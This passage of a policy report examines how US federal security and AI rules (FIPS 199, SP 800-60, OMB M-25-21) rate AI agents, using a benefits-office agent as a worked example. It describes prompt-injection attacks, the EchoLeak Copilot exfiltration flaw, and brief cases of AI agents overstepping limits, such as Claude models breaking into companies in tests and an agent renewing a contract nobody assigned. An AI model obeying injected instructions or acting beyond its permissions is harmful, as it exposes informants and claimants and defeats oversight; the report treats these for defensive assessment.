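Some harms fit neither reading well. If the agent misreads a regulation and emails a claimant the wrong deadline, the claimant may lose benefits. Yet the agent has disclosed no secrets, the regulation and the claimant's record are unchanged, and every system is running. Harm to outsiders, such as the companies that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests, also fits poorly, because the calculation rates only the information that the system handles.

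SP 800-60 does offer a way to take such harms into account. It suggests that agencies record potential impacts on other organizations, and it allows an agency to raise a system's rating for "reasons other than its information", such as the system's visibility to the public or the number of other systems that rely on it. An assessor could reasonably add the actions an agent can take without approval to these reasons. But the guide has no scale for actions, so the assessor would have to decide without guidance whether sending unreviewed email should raise the rating by one level, two or none.

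### The unfinished revision

NIST might have dealt with these questions when it began to revise SP 800-60, but the draft it published in January 2024 was still at the outline stage. Much of it is headings and notes on what each part will cover, and it has no provisional ratings. NIST said it aimed to handle privacy better and update the catalogue of information types.

NIST's draft describes the job of security programs as protection from "unauthorized system activity or behavior". An agent's edit to a record that nobody wanted changed could fit that description, even if the agent's account had permission to make it. But the phrase appears in parentheses in a passage about how security differs from privacy, which is too little to show that NIST has decided whether such an edit counts as unauthorized.

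Comments closed on 18 March 2024, and NIST planned to follow the outline with a full public draft. In early December 2026, NIST's page for the revision still listed only the January 2024 version. The latest sign of progress is in *NIST Updates* (Takamura, 2026), a set of slides for an April forum of federal security and privacy staff, which lists a revised second volume, the one with the catalogue, among upcoming publications. According to the slides, the existing catalogue is also available as a dataset, which makes the old ratings easier to look up but doesn't change them. NIST lists no version of FIPS 199 after February 2004.

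An office that rates an agent today therefore relies on a catalogue from 2008 and a definition of integrity from 2004. It should record, next to the integrity rating, which reading of "unauthorized" it used. Otherwise the next assessor may apply the other reading without noticing.

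## Rating access to several data sources together

The benefits agent received a moderate confidentiality rating under the high-water mark, but it can match the case numbers in the fraud notes to the names and addresses in the database. This would produce a list of informants with their home addresses, which neither source contains on its own.

That list probably deserves a high rating. In its catalogue of information types, NIST starts criminal investigation information at moderate confidentiality but raises it to high where disclosure could threaten someone's life, and it is particularly concerned about information that reveals an informant's identity or location. The same entry allows a low or moderate rating when the crimes are not violent, the losses are not large and the suspect has no history of violence. Much benefit fraud fits that description, but the office can't be sure that every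 suspect in its files does, and one violent suspect is enough to justify a high rating for the whole list.

### Why the highest rating isn't enough

Let c(X) be the confidentiality rating of everything a reader could learn from a set of sources X. Call the fraud notes N and the database D. Separately, both rate moderate, so the high-water mark gives moderate:

max(c(N), c(D)) = max(moderate, moderate) = moderate

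Together they identify the informants:

c(N and D together) = high

The high-water mark gives combined access the highest rating of any single source, never a higher one. This is correct only when the sources together reveal nothing more harmful than the most harmful source reveals alone.

A different formula wouldn't fix this if it still used only the ratings. A rule that two moderate ratings make a high one would correctly rate the notes and the database together as high, because the notes contain the case numbers of informants who need protection and the database shows who they are. But it would also give a high rating to the mailbox and the database together, which should be moderate because joining them mostly tells the agent which claimant wrote which letter. Both pairs consist of two moderate ratings, so a formula that uses only the ratings can't distinguish them.

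Raising the fraud notes to high would rate this agent correctly but overrate an archive that holds only the notes and can't be used to identify anyone. It's better to add a row to the table for the list of informants, as the office did for the payment instructions that the agent writes. With confidentiality set to high in that row, the ordinary calculation gives the right rating.

The hard part is noticing that the row for the combined data is missing. Column headings don't help, as NIST's 2024 draft illustrates with three lists that look identical. The list of informants has the same columns as the claimant database but includes fewer people. It is dangerous because of why those people are on it, which the agent learns from the notes. The draft also warns that some types of information create no privacy risk until someone combines them with others.

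### Raising the level by judgment

Since 2008, federal guidance has let agencies rate a system above any single type of information in it. Under SP 800-60, by Stine and colleagues, an agency finds the highest value for each security objective across the information types, can adjust those values, and then takes the highest of them as the system's rating. Stine and colleagues list aggregation and critical functionality as the most common reasons for a system to rate higher than the information it contains.

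Aggregation can reveal a pattern in a large amount of one type of information, as well as across different types. Leaking one claimant's address does the office little harm, though it may do the claimant more. Leaking 400,000 addresses would let a swindler find everyone in a town who lives on benefits. The payment system caps the agent's payments, but the inventory lists no cap on its emails, so the assessor should consider a leak of the whole database and not just one record.

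Critical functionality concerns the systems that depend on this one. Weather data may matter little in itself, but air traffic controllers use it to land aircraft. Stine and colleagues observe that a loss of integrity usually does the most damage when someone acts on the altered information. At the benefits office, changing a claimant's address misdirects letters, but if the office paid by posted cheque, the same change would divert the claimant's monthly income.

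The guide has a firmer rule for networks and other shared infrastructure, which own no information themselves. A network takes the highest rating of any system it supports. An agent with broad access is similar, since most of what it reads belongs to other teams, and their ratings are a sensible place to start. But those ratings can be too high or too low for the agent. A system that pays every claimant in the country might rate high, even though the agent can queue only 200 payments a day in it. Because the network rule also takes a maximum, it still doesn't account for the list of informants, which isn't in any of the connected systems.

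The guide is brief about what officials have to do. Stine and colleagues write that system levels "must be assessed in the context of system mission and function", but their wording on aggregation is softer. If a review finds that the combined information is more sensitive, the levels "may need to be adjusted to a higher level". They don't explain how to look for dangerous combinations, how much extra sensitivity justifies a change, or whether to go up by one level or two. They suggest a written statement of what the aggregation is, which objective it affects and how the level changes. But the reasons for rating a system above its parts appear only in a list of things that agencies "may consider" adding to the security plan. An office that looked for dangerous combinations and found none could therefore have the same file as one that never looked.

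Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, since no formula can derive the combined rating from the separate ones. It was also easier to tolerate in 2008, when a person usually had to get access to two databases and write a query to join them. Stine and colleagues already saw that tools for aggregation and inference were spreading and improving. An AI agent is one of those tools, with a permanent connection to the data, and an ordinary question from a claimant might be enough to make it join the databases.

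### When a stranger can steer the agent

How bad a leak could be depends on what data the agent can join across sources, while its other connections determine whether an outsider could cause one. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker might have written, and a way to communicate externally.

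To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read hostile content, have access to private data, and have an outbound channel. The hostile content carries the attacker's instructions, a technique Willison named prompt injection, and the outbound channel delivers the data. If the agent reads strangers' mail and can reply but has no private data, a malicious message can't extract anything valuable. If it has private data and an outbound channel but reads nothing from outsiders, it could still leak data by mistake, but a stranger can't give it instructions.

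The high-water mark doesn't account for this. The mailbox's moderate rating covers the harm from leaked or falsified mail, but not what a message might get the agent to do with the database. Sending email has no rating because it isn't an information type.

Outbound channels are also easy to overlook. Willison points out that an agent can pass data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image, or showing a user a link to click, so an agent with no email tool may still be able to leak data. A single connector can supply the whole combination of untrusted content, private data, and an outbound channel. Willison's example is a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments written by anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

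An attacker can affect the size of a loss as well as its likelihood, so attacks matter even to an impact level, which assumes the loss has already happened. If the agent accidentally emails an informant's name to a random claimant, the claimant will probably be puzzled and delete it, but if a suspect writes in and gets the agent to send the same name, the informant may be in danger. An attacker can also ask for the whole list of informants. Since NIST defines impact by the harm that "could be expected", a well-known method of attack also makes that harm harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

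### The EchoLeak flaw

In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a company's mail and documents. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that the flaw, known as EchoLeak, could have let outsiders extract sensitive data from Copilot's context (the material available to it while it answers) without the user doing anything. Aim Security discovered the flaw and told Microsoft in January (Willison, 2025), and the details came out in June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

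INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. That score describes the flaw and is the same for every customer. Each customer's potential loss depended on what its Copilot could read, so the score can't replace an impact level.

The flaw also bypassed Copilot's permission system. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers who found it objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. An assessor checking the permissions one at a time could have found each reasonable.

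One flaw with no known victims is weak evidence of how often such thefts happen, but it does suggest that a large company with a strong security team can ship the dangerous combination. Willison lists fourteen similar findings from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. An office that connects its own tools has to make such fixes itself.

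### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

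If a task needs all of them, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. The rule is broader than Willison's combination because C includes changes as well as messages. For example, an attacker who gets the benefits agent to alter a record does harm without stealing any data.

The benefits agent has all three properties. Staff approve only its payments, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't send emails or edit records by itself. Refusing mail from the public (removing A) would defeat its purpose. Taking away the notes, the database and old mail (removing B) would leave an agent that can answer only general questions. Having staff approve every email and edit would satisfy the rule but use up much of the time the agent saves. Meta admits that some useful applications don't fit the rule well, such as background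 processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

The phrase "in one session" also needs care, because a session can have property A even if the agent never opens the mailbox. The database also holds claimants' words, so a hostile sentence that arrived by email in March could still be in a record that the agent opens in June, even if the June session starts with an empty context.

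The rule is a good test for dangerous combinations but a poor measure of their impact. It counts private data only as present or absent, so a list of newsletter subscribers satisfies B just as a list of informants does. Following the rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, as Meta acknowledges. And an agent can satisfy the rule through human approval, but approval is a safeguard, so it doesn't lower an impact level set before safeguards are considered.

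### Rate the paths, then the joins

An assessor can combine these ideas without a complicated method. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises reviewing each capability "alone and in combination" and tracing the path from untrusted input to a consequential effect.

The assessor first rates each of the twelve access paths in the inventory by the worst harm one could reasonably expect from it. For the benefits agent, emailing wrong advice about the regulations rates low, in line with the low integrity rating the office gave the regulations. The other eleven paths rate moderate. The assessor also notes the objective at stake in each rating, which is mostly confidentiality for emails and mostly integrity for edits and payments.

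The next step is to look at sources together. With n sources and m actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1) × m combinations, because there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose one or more sources. The benefits agent, with four sources and three actions, has 15 × 3 = 45 combinations, of which 12 use a single source and 33 join two or more. An agent with ten sources and five actions has 1,023 × 5 = 5,115, which is too many to review by hand. But ten sources make only 45 pairs, and most of those need only a quick look.

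Combining two sources can change the rating if they share something that links them, such as a case number, a name or an account. It can also change the rating if outsiders can write to the agent through one source and want something in the other. Public regulations add nothing to what the agent can reveal about anyone, so the assessor can drop the three pairs that include them, which leaves three.

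| Sources joined | What links them | What the agent could reveal | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud notes and database | Case numbers | Names and addresses of informants | High |
| Fraud notes and mailbox | Case numbers that claimants quote in letters | Names of some informants | High |
| Mailbox and database | Names and case numbers | A fuller file on a claimant | Moderate |

The second row is easy to miss. Informants in this office have case numbers because they are also claimants, and claimants' letters include both their names and their case numbers. Disconnecting the database would therefore protect only informants who had never written to the office.

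Checking sources in pairs can miss dangers that arise from a chain of links. Suppose the office also connected a schedule of home visits listed by name. The schedule would have no direct link to the fraud notes, but the agent could go from the notes to the database to the schedule and work out when an informant expects a visitor. So the assessor follows each chain of links until it leads to nothing new. If only the rating matters, the search can end when an objective reaches high, the top level. Someone who wants to reduce the danger needs to find every join that causes it.

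Actions can also combine, sometimes without any attacker. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of entering into contracts. The assessor should therefore ask what the agent could achieve by taking two permitted actions in a row.

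The benefits agent's category is now H-M-L instead of M-M-L, so under the high-water mark the whole system becomes high-impact. Requiring approval for emails wouldn't be enough to contain the danger. OpenAI warns that approving what an agent sends doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. This agent could write an informant's name into an ordinary record, where far more staff would see it.

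### Whether every agent ends up high

One objection to this method is that it will rate every agent high, because with enough sources some combination will always look dangerous. If every agent has the same level, the levels don't help anyone decide which agents to review first. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) raised a similar concern about connected systems. It pointed out that attackers could use a weakly defended system as a base for attacking more important ones, and asked whether any connected system could still rate low. It concluded that matching controls to risk still made sense, but that giving a single system a meaningful level was getting harder.

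Combining data sources raises the impact level only if the result meets the definition of high, which requires something like a threat to life or a major financial loss. Most combinations fall far short of that. For example, an agent that combines a newsletter's subscriber list with its delivery records learns who received the newsletter. The words "could be expected" also exclude far-fetched chains of inference. What counts as far-fetched changes as models improve, and an assessor in 2026 should assume that an agent can follow any link a patient clerk could.

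When an agent does come out high, the list of joins often points to a cheap remedy. Of the fifteen possible sets of the benefits agent's sources, six rate high, and all six include the fraud notes. The agent needs only one fact from those notes, which is whether a claim is under investigation. If the investigators put a yes-or-no marker on each claim and the office removed the agent's access to the notes, the agent could still avoid paying suspicious claims. An attacker might learn that someone was under investigation, which is bad enough for a moderate rating, but not who had informed on them. The agent would go back to M-M-L. (Splitting it into two agents might look like another solution, but not if the two can pass each other what they read.)

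The objection is stronger against assistants that can search an employee's entire mailbox, shared files and calendar. Nobody can list all the connections between items in such a collection, and in an office that handles dangerous secrets the accurate rating will often be high. An organization with many such assistants can still decide which to address first by estimating what OpenAI calls the "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible after enforced controls. An assistant that can only show its answers to the employee who asked would rank well below one that can also send mail on its own, even though both have the same impact level.

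## Testing whether the use affects rights or safety

Joining the fraud notes to the database raised the benefits agent to the high level, but a security rating doesn't show whether the agent's ordinary work could wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. Federal agencies check for that with a separate test from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The test classifies a use of AI as either "high-impact" or not. A high-impact use doesn't imply a high security level under FIPS 199, or the reverse. An agent that only files informants' letters could have a high security level and no high-impact use, while one that decides small benefit claims could have a moderate security level and a plainly high-impact use.

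### From two categories to one

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as M-24-10, defined two categories of AI, safety-impacting and rights-impacting. AI was safety-impacting if its output led directly to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action that concerned a specific person or organization and had a legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. For each category, OMB listed 14 purposes that it presumed to qualify, from controlling electrical grids to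 deciding who is eligible for benefits.

In April 2025 the Executive Office of the President replaced that memo with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into high-impact AI. A use now qualifies if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
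3. access to critical government services or resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) emphasized how much of the earlier framework survived, which is fair, but some small wording changes matter for agents. The 2024 safety definition covered any output that "produces an action" with the potential to do serious harm. That fits agents well, because their output is often a command that a tool carries out immediately. M-25-21 has no such clause, so an action counts only if the output is a principal basis for it. The presumption is also narrower, since in 2024 it applied to AI that controlled or significantly influenced a listed outcome, and it now applies to AI that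 is a principal basis for one.

OMB also shortened the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact. Brookings noted that the list no longer includes election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. OMB also removed recommendations on child custody. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the definition, but an agency no longer has to explain in writing why one of them doesn't. The definition became broader in one respect, because an effect on rights no longer has to come from a decision about a specific person.

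M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026. On 27 August, OPM, the government's human resources agency, told departments in its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) to follow M-25-21 wherever the two memos conflict. The White House list of OMB memos is weaker evidence. It showed no successor as of 9 July, but it also keeps memos that OMB has rescinded.

### The test step by step

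The test doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow it. Everyone else goes through these steps:

1. Identify the use, meaning the specific job the AI does for the agency.
2. Check whether the use falls into one of the 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact.
3. Ask whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a significant effect on any of the six interests in the definition.
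4. If the use is in a presumed category but doesn't meet the definition, document the reasons.
5. If the use is high-impact, apply the minimum practices, obtain a waiver, or run the use as a pilot.

Five of the presumed categories concern physical danger: critical infrastructure and emergency services, robots and vehicles, attack and active defence, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment or structures that could hurt people if they failed. The other ten are health care, the security of government buildings, sanctions and export controls, limits on protected speech, law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in public places, federal benefits and services, federal employment, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision. The list isn't exhaustive, so a use outside all 15 still has to go through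 the third step.

Rebutting the presumption has become easier. Under OMB's 2024 memo, only the agency's chief AI officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the result to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document if it asks. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time, and the agency has to publish a summary. But the first judgment may now come from someone who wants the project to go ahead. CNSS avoided this by letting the owners of information, rather than the team running a system, set the impact levels.

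### What makes an output a principal basis

OMB never defined "principal basis", although most of the test depends on it. It did explain that AI can contribute to an important decision without its output being a principal basis for it, and that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The definition uses the phrase "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one.

OPM offers the most detailed official reading. Its reasoning is stricter than its lenient conclusion about hiring tools suggests. OPM asks what actually justifies the decision. If an official examines the source documents, applies the relevant rule and records reasons that refer to those documents, that review justifies the decision. If the official only repeats the AI's reasons, or approves its results without checking the record, the AI's output is a principal basis even though a person signed the form.

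OPM developed these views on hiring in consultation with OMB, but they aren't official OMB determinations and don't bind an office that pays benefits. The reasoning isn't specific to hiring, though, so the benefits office could apply it to the staff who approve the agent's payments. On an ordinary day of 20 payments, one full-time reviewer would have 24 minutes for each, which is probably enough to open the file and work out what the office owes. At the limit of 200, the reviewer would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and could end up approving payments without properly checking them, even though the procedure hadn't changed. If the office wants to rely on staff approval to rebut the presumption, it should cap payments at the number its staff can properly check.

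OPM has a reason to want fewer hiring tools in the category. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post about the memo, it complained that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the standard while hiring took an average of 87 days. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still fall outside the category. For example, a summary that leaves out an applicant's main qualification may influence even an official who reads the whole file afterwards. OPM's safeguard is that the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. This is sensible but hard to audit, because a file can show which documents an official cited but not how carefully the official read them.

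Independent review also requires staff, and some agencies now have fewer. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, believes the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. Rojas would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and well-protected networks. Those conditions are reasonable, but an agency that lets agents work alone can no longer argue that an official's review justifies each decision, so more of its uses should count as high-impact.

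### One agent, several answers

The benefits office might describe its agent's purpose as "answering claimants and correcting their records". That description is too broad to test because it covers tasks with very different effects on people, so the table divides the work into five uses.

| Use | Presumed category | Is the output a principal basis? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a public rule by email | None | Usually not, since no decision follows directly | Not high-impact |
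| Correct an address | None | Yes, because nobody reviews the edit | Probably not high-impact, because the effect is usually small |
| Record an income change that alters eligibility | Federal benefits | Yes, because nobody reviews the edit | High-impact |
| Queue a payment the office owes | Federal benefits | Depends on how thoroughly staff review it | High-impact unless the office can rebut the presumption |
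| Hold back a payment because of the fraud notes | Federal benefits | Yes, if the agent alone decides that the notes apply | High-impact if the claimant loses needed income |

The address correction falls outside the high-impact category only because its effect is usually small. The agent's output is clearly a principal basis for the edit, since nobody else decides whether to make it. When an agent acts without approval, an agency can't keep the use out of the category by arguing that the AI merely informs a human decision, as agencies often do for other uses. If a claimant's address determined which benefits she could receive, the correction would probably be high-impact too.

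The agent's permission to edit records also lets it change a claimant's reported income. The benefits category explicitly includes determining whether someone remains eligible, so an income change that could end a benefit is high-impact unless the office can show that a person independently made the decision. The held payment is easier to overlook because nothing visible happens, but OMB's description of risk covers it by including cases in which AI "silently declines to take an action".

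The Executive Office of the President applies these rules to a system's AI functions, not necessarily to the whole system. The benefits office could therefore apply the minimum practices to income changes and payments but not to address corrections, as long as something enforces the separation. If one permission lets the agent edit both fields, an instruction to leave income alone doesn't reliably prevent it from changing a claimant's income. The office should either block the agent from editing the income field and send letters about income changes to caseworkers, or treat all the agent's editing as high-impact.

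### Practices, waivers and pilots

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. For the income changes, the benefits office would have to test the agent on realistic letters before deployment, including confusing ones, and complete the written impact assessment. It would then have to monitor the results, train its caseworkers and give claimants a way to appeal to a person. OMB also wants a fail-safe where practicable. In this office, a database rule could hold changes that would stop a benefit until a caseworker has looked at them. Claimants and staff should also have a way to send feedback.

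Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that M-25-21 drops several of the 2024 memo's requirements, including the plain-language public notice, the option to deal with a person instead of the AI, and the duty to look for and reduce discrimination in advance. The older memo also required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them. That notice would have been especially useful to a claimant who lost her benefit because the agent misread her letter. She can still appeal, but without the notice she might not think to ask whether software had misread it.

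A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The quoted wording is the same in the previous administration's memo, although Langevin considers the current standard more permissive. The officer has to make the decision personally, renew it every year, and report it to OMB. An agency that asks for a waiver accepts that the use is high-impact instead of rebutting that presumption. OPM advises agencies to keep waivers and rebuttals in separate documents.

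Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit for either scale or duration. For an agent, the number of people in the trial is a poor measure of scale. A pilot with 100 volunteers could still expose 400,000 people's addresses if the benefits office gave the agent its normal database access. A pilot of an agent should limit what the agent can access as well as whom it serves.

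This exemption could matter for many federal projects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed.

### Access that no declared use mentions

OMB's test starts from what an agency uses its AI for, or expects to use it for. The Executive Office of the President similarly asks for safeguards in proportion to the "anticipated risk from its intended use". The benefits office doesn't intend its agent to send informants' names to suspects, so it would leave that possibility out of its list of uses, even though it may be the worst thing the agent could do. Another office could run the same agent without access to the fraud notes, describe its purpose in the same words, and honestly give the same answers.

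Testing declared uses works for a program that reads X-rays, because its output is always a reading of an X-ray. It works less well for an agent, which can use its permissions in ways that nobody listed. The argument for testing declared uses is still a good one, because almost any software with an email account could do something terrible, and an agency that had to assess every misuse it could imagine would never finish. The government also affects people's rights mainly through what it regularly does with a tool.

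The office can close much of this gap with the inventory it already has. After testing the declared uses, the assessor checks whether any action the agent could take through each access path or dangerous combination of sources would meet OMB's definition. Emailing an informant's name would, because it affects the informant's privacy and safety and nobody reviews the email. The office should remove such access unless the agent needs it, in which case the assessor should add the possible action to the file and apply the practices to it. OMB doesn't require this, but it encourages agencies to identify additional context-specific risks.

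### Outcomes that take several steps

Suppose a claimant emails the office to report that she earned $900 from a one-off job. The agent enters $900 as her monthly income. The payment software then applies its fixed rules and stops her benefit, and the agent sends her a notice.

An assessor who considered these steps separately might not classify any of them as high-impact. Reading a letter is a form of summarizing, entering a number is clerical work, and the notice reports a decision already made. The payment software, which stopped the benefit, isn't AI under M-25-21, because OMB excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. Yet the claimant lost her benefit because an AI model mistook a single payment for a monthly one.

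OPM's memo addresses a similar chain, in which AI drafts the qualification requirements for a job and the agency later judges applicants by them. The AI doesn't reject anyone, but OPM considers the drafting high-impact unless someone validates the requirements against the job's actual duties before the agency uses them. By the same reasoning, the agent's income entry is high-impact unless someone checks it before the payment software acts on it.

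Starting from the outcome and working backwards is therefore better. For each result that could seriously affect a person, the assessor looks for every AI output that would change the result if it were wrong and that nobody would check in time. This can include simple software, such as an AI program that turns scanned letters into text, which would cause the same loss if it misread $90 as $900. Including it is reasonable because the claimant needs protection from either mistake, and one check just before the benefit stops would catch both.

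### Commercial products and the security of data

M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map applications. An assistant built into an office email program might seem to fit that exclusion, even if it can now search every mailbox and send messages.

The exclusion of some commercial software from the term "AI system" probably has a limited effect, because OMB's memo M-25-21 defines high-impact AI in terms of "AI" and covers any AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* also tells agencies to report AI embedded in other software and to list every high-impact use individually. An agency would therefore be wrong to skip the test just because the agent came with its email program. But M-25-21 uses "AI system" in parts of its rules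 on monitoring and reassessment, so an agency could argue that those parts don't apply to such a product. OMB could remove this ambiguity by using one term throughout.

OMB's definition of risk leaves a larger gap around data security. It limits "risks from the use of AI" to risks that affect the outcomes of decisions or actions. It includes attempts to manipulate AI but expressly excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. A forged letter that got the agent to change a claimant's income would therefore fit the definition, because it would corrupt a decision about her. A letter that got the agent to reveal the fraud notes would fit much less clearly, although both attacks exploit the same weakness.

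Another process already covers security. An official has to authorize a federal information system before it goes into operation, and the ratings and controls from FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 are part of that process. OMB states that its review of AI uses is separate from this authorization and doesn't replace it. The division makes sense, since a second security review would duplicate work and might contradict the first. It also means that finding a use isn't high-impact under M-25-21 doesn't show that the agent is safe to connect.

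This reply works well for leaks, which the security ratings can cover if the assessor considers sources in combination. It is weaker for harmful actions taken with valid permissions. The security rating depends on the information and doesn't measure what an agent can do with it, while OMB's test covers actions only if they are part of a declared use. An undeclared but permitted action can therefore fall outside both reviews, especially if different people conduct them and neither group sees the other's file.

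OMB's 2024 memo directed agencies to use existing mechanisms such as system authorization to enforce its AI practices wherever possible, and required chief AI officers to help evaluate authorizations in light of AI risks. M-25-21 asks agencies to update their authorization policies for AI but gives chief AI officers no such role. An agency can still connect system authorization to its AI review by having both reviewers work from the same inventory of permissions.

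### How agents appear in federal inventories

Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year and state which are high-impact. In 2025, they listed 3,611 uses and classified 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 215 of the high-impact uses belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department classified 59% of its 367 uses as high-impact, compared with about 7% for all other agencies combined.

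Part of the difference must come from the department's work, since it runs hospitals and health care is a presumed category. But agencies may also apply the test differently. FedScoop found substantial variation in how they disclose high-impact uses. According to its article *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded in September that the agency needed better classifications for these uses.

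Merging the two categories into one doesn't seem to have reduced the number of flagged uses. Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the total. The number then rose while the share fell. The share is hard to interpret because the inventories grew so quickly, by 69% according to Brookings and 105% according to GovExec. The two started from different totals for 2024.

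Uses that appear in both years are better evidence. Among those Brookings could match, 175 that had been rights- or safety-impacting became high-impact, and 32 lost their status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses entered the category for the first time. The "principal basis" wording therefore excluded some important uses, but not most of them.

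A high-impact label doesn't guarantee that the safeguards exist. Brookings found that agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about risk management for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. The safeguards may exist even where that information is missing, and agencies published the inventories before or around the April 2026 deadline for the required practices. Even so, an outsider can't tell from most entries whether the agency followed those practices.

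Agents are even harder to find in the inventories. OMB's 2025 form has fields for the type of AI, its outputs, whether it involves personal information and whether the system has a security authorization. It has no field for the tools the AI can call, the sources it can read, or the actions it can take without approval. The benefits office could describe its agent's emails, edits and payments under "outputs", but nothing on the form would prompt the office to mention the fraud notes.

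Some agents may not have their own inventory entry. OMB lets agencies report 20 common kinds of commercial AI use collectively unless they are high-impact. These include sorting incoming email, drafting documents, searching agency information, writing code and managing security controls. An assistant that did several of these jobs with wide access to an agency's files could appear only as a few items on a standard list. Collective reporting saves a great deal of paperwork for harmless tools, but it means the inventories can't show how many federal agents have broad access. Adding a short field for permissions would help, at least for AI that can change records or send messages without approval.

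### The EU's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also classifies AI by what people use it for, but it binds companies as well as public bodies. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, some of which use a compute threshold, but otherwise puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing or revoking those benefits. If the benefits office were in the EU, the agent's income changes would probably be high-risk.

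The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The current text of the Act gives the date that applies to a planned deployment.

The European classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This moves much of the decision from the office that uses the agent to its supplier. A company that sells a general office assistant may have no high-risk purpose in mind. If a benefits office then uses the assistant to decide who is eligible, the office can take on the provider's legal duties. The Act also exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, which might include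 correcting an address, but the exemption never applies if the system profiles people. As in the United States, connecting the agent to the fraud notes wouldn't change its classification unless someone also changed its stated purpose.

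## Using frontier-model thresholds to judge the model

The EU's high-risk list classifies AI by its use, but the AI Act also classifies the underlying models. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. (The briefing also gives the new start date for the high-risk list, 2 December 2027.) A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the benefits agent, can do many different tasks. Above a frontier-model threshold, extra duties apply to such a model or its developer. Some thresholds are based on what went into the model, chiefly computing power, and others on what the model can do in tests.

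Knowing whether its model counts as "frontier" would give the benefits office some indication of whether the agent will stay within its permissions, but little indication of what the agent can do with them. The thresholds appeal to people who have to rate agents because somebody else has already done the work, and the office could look up its model's status in a minute.

### The EU's compute line

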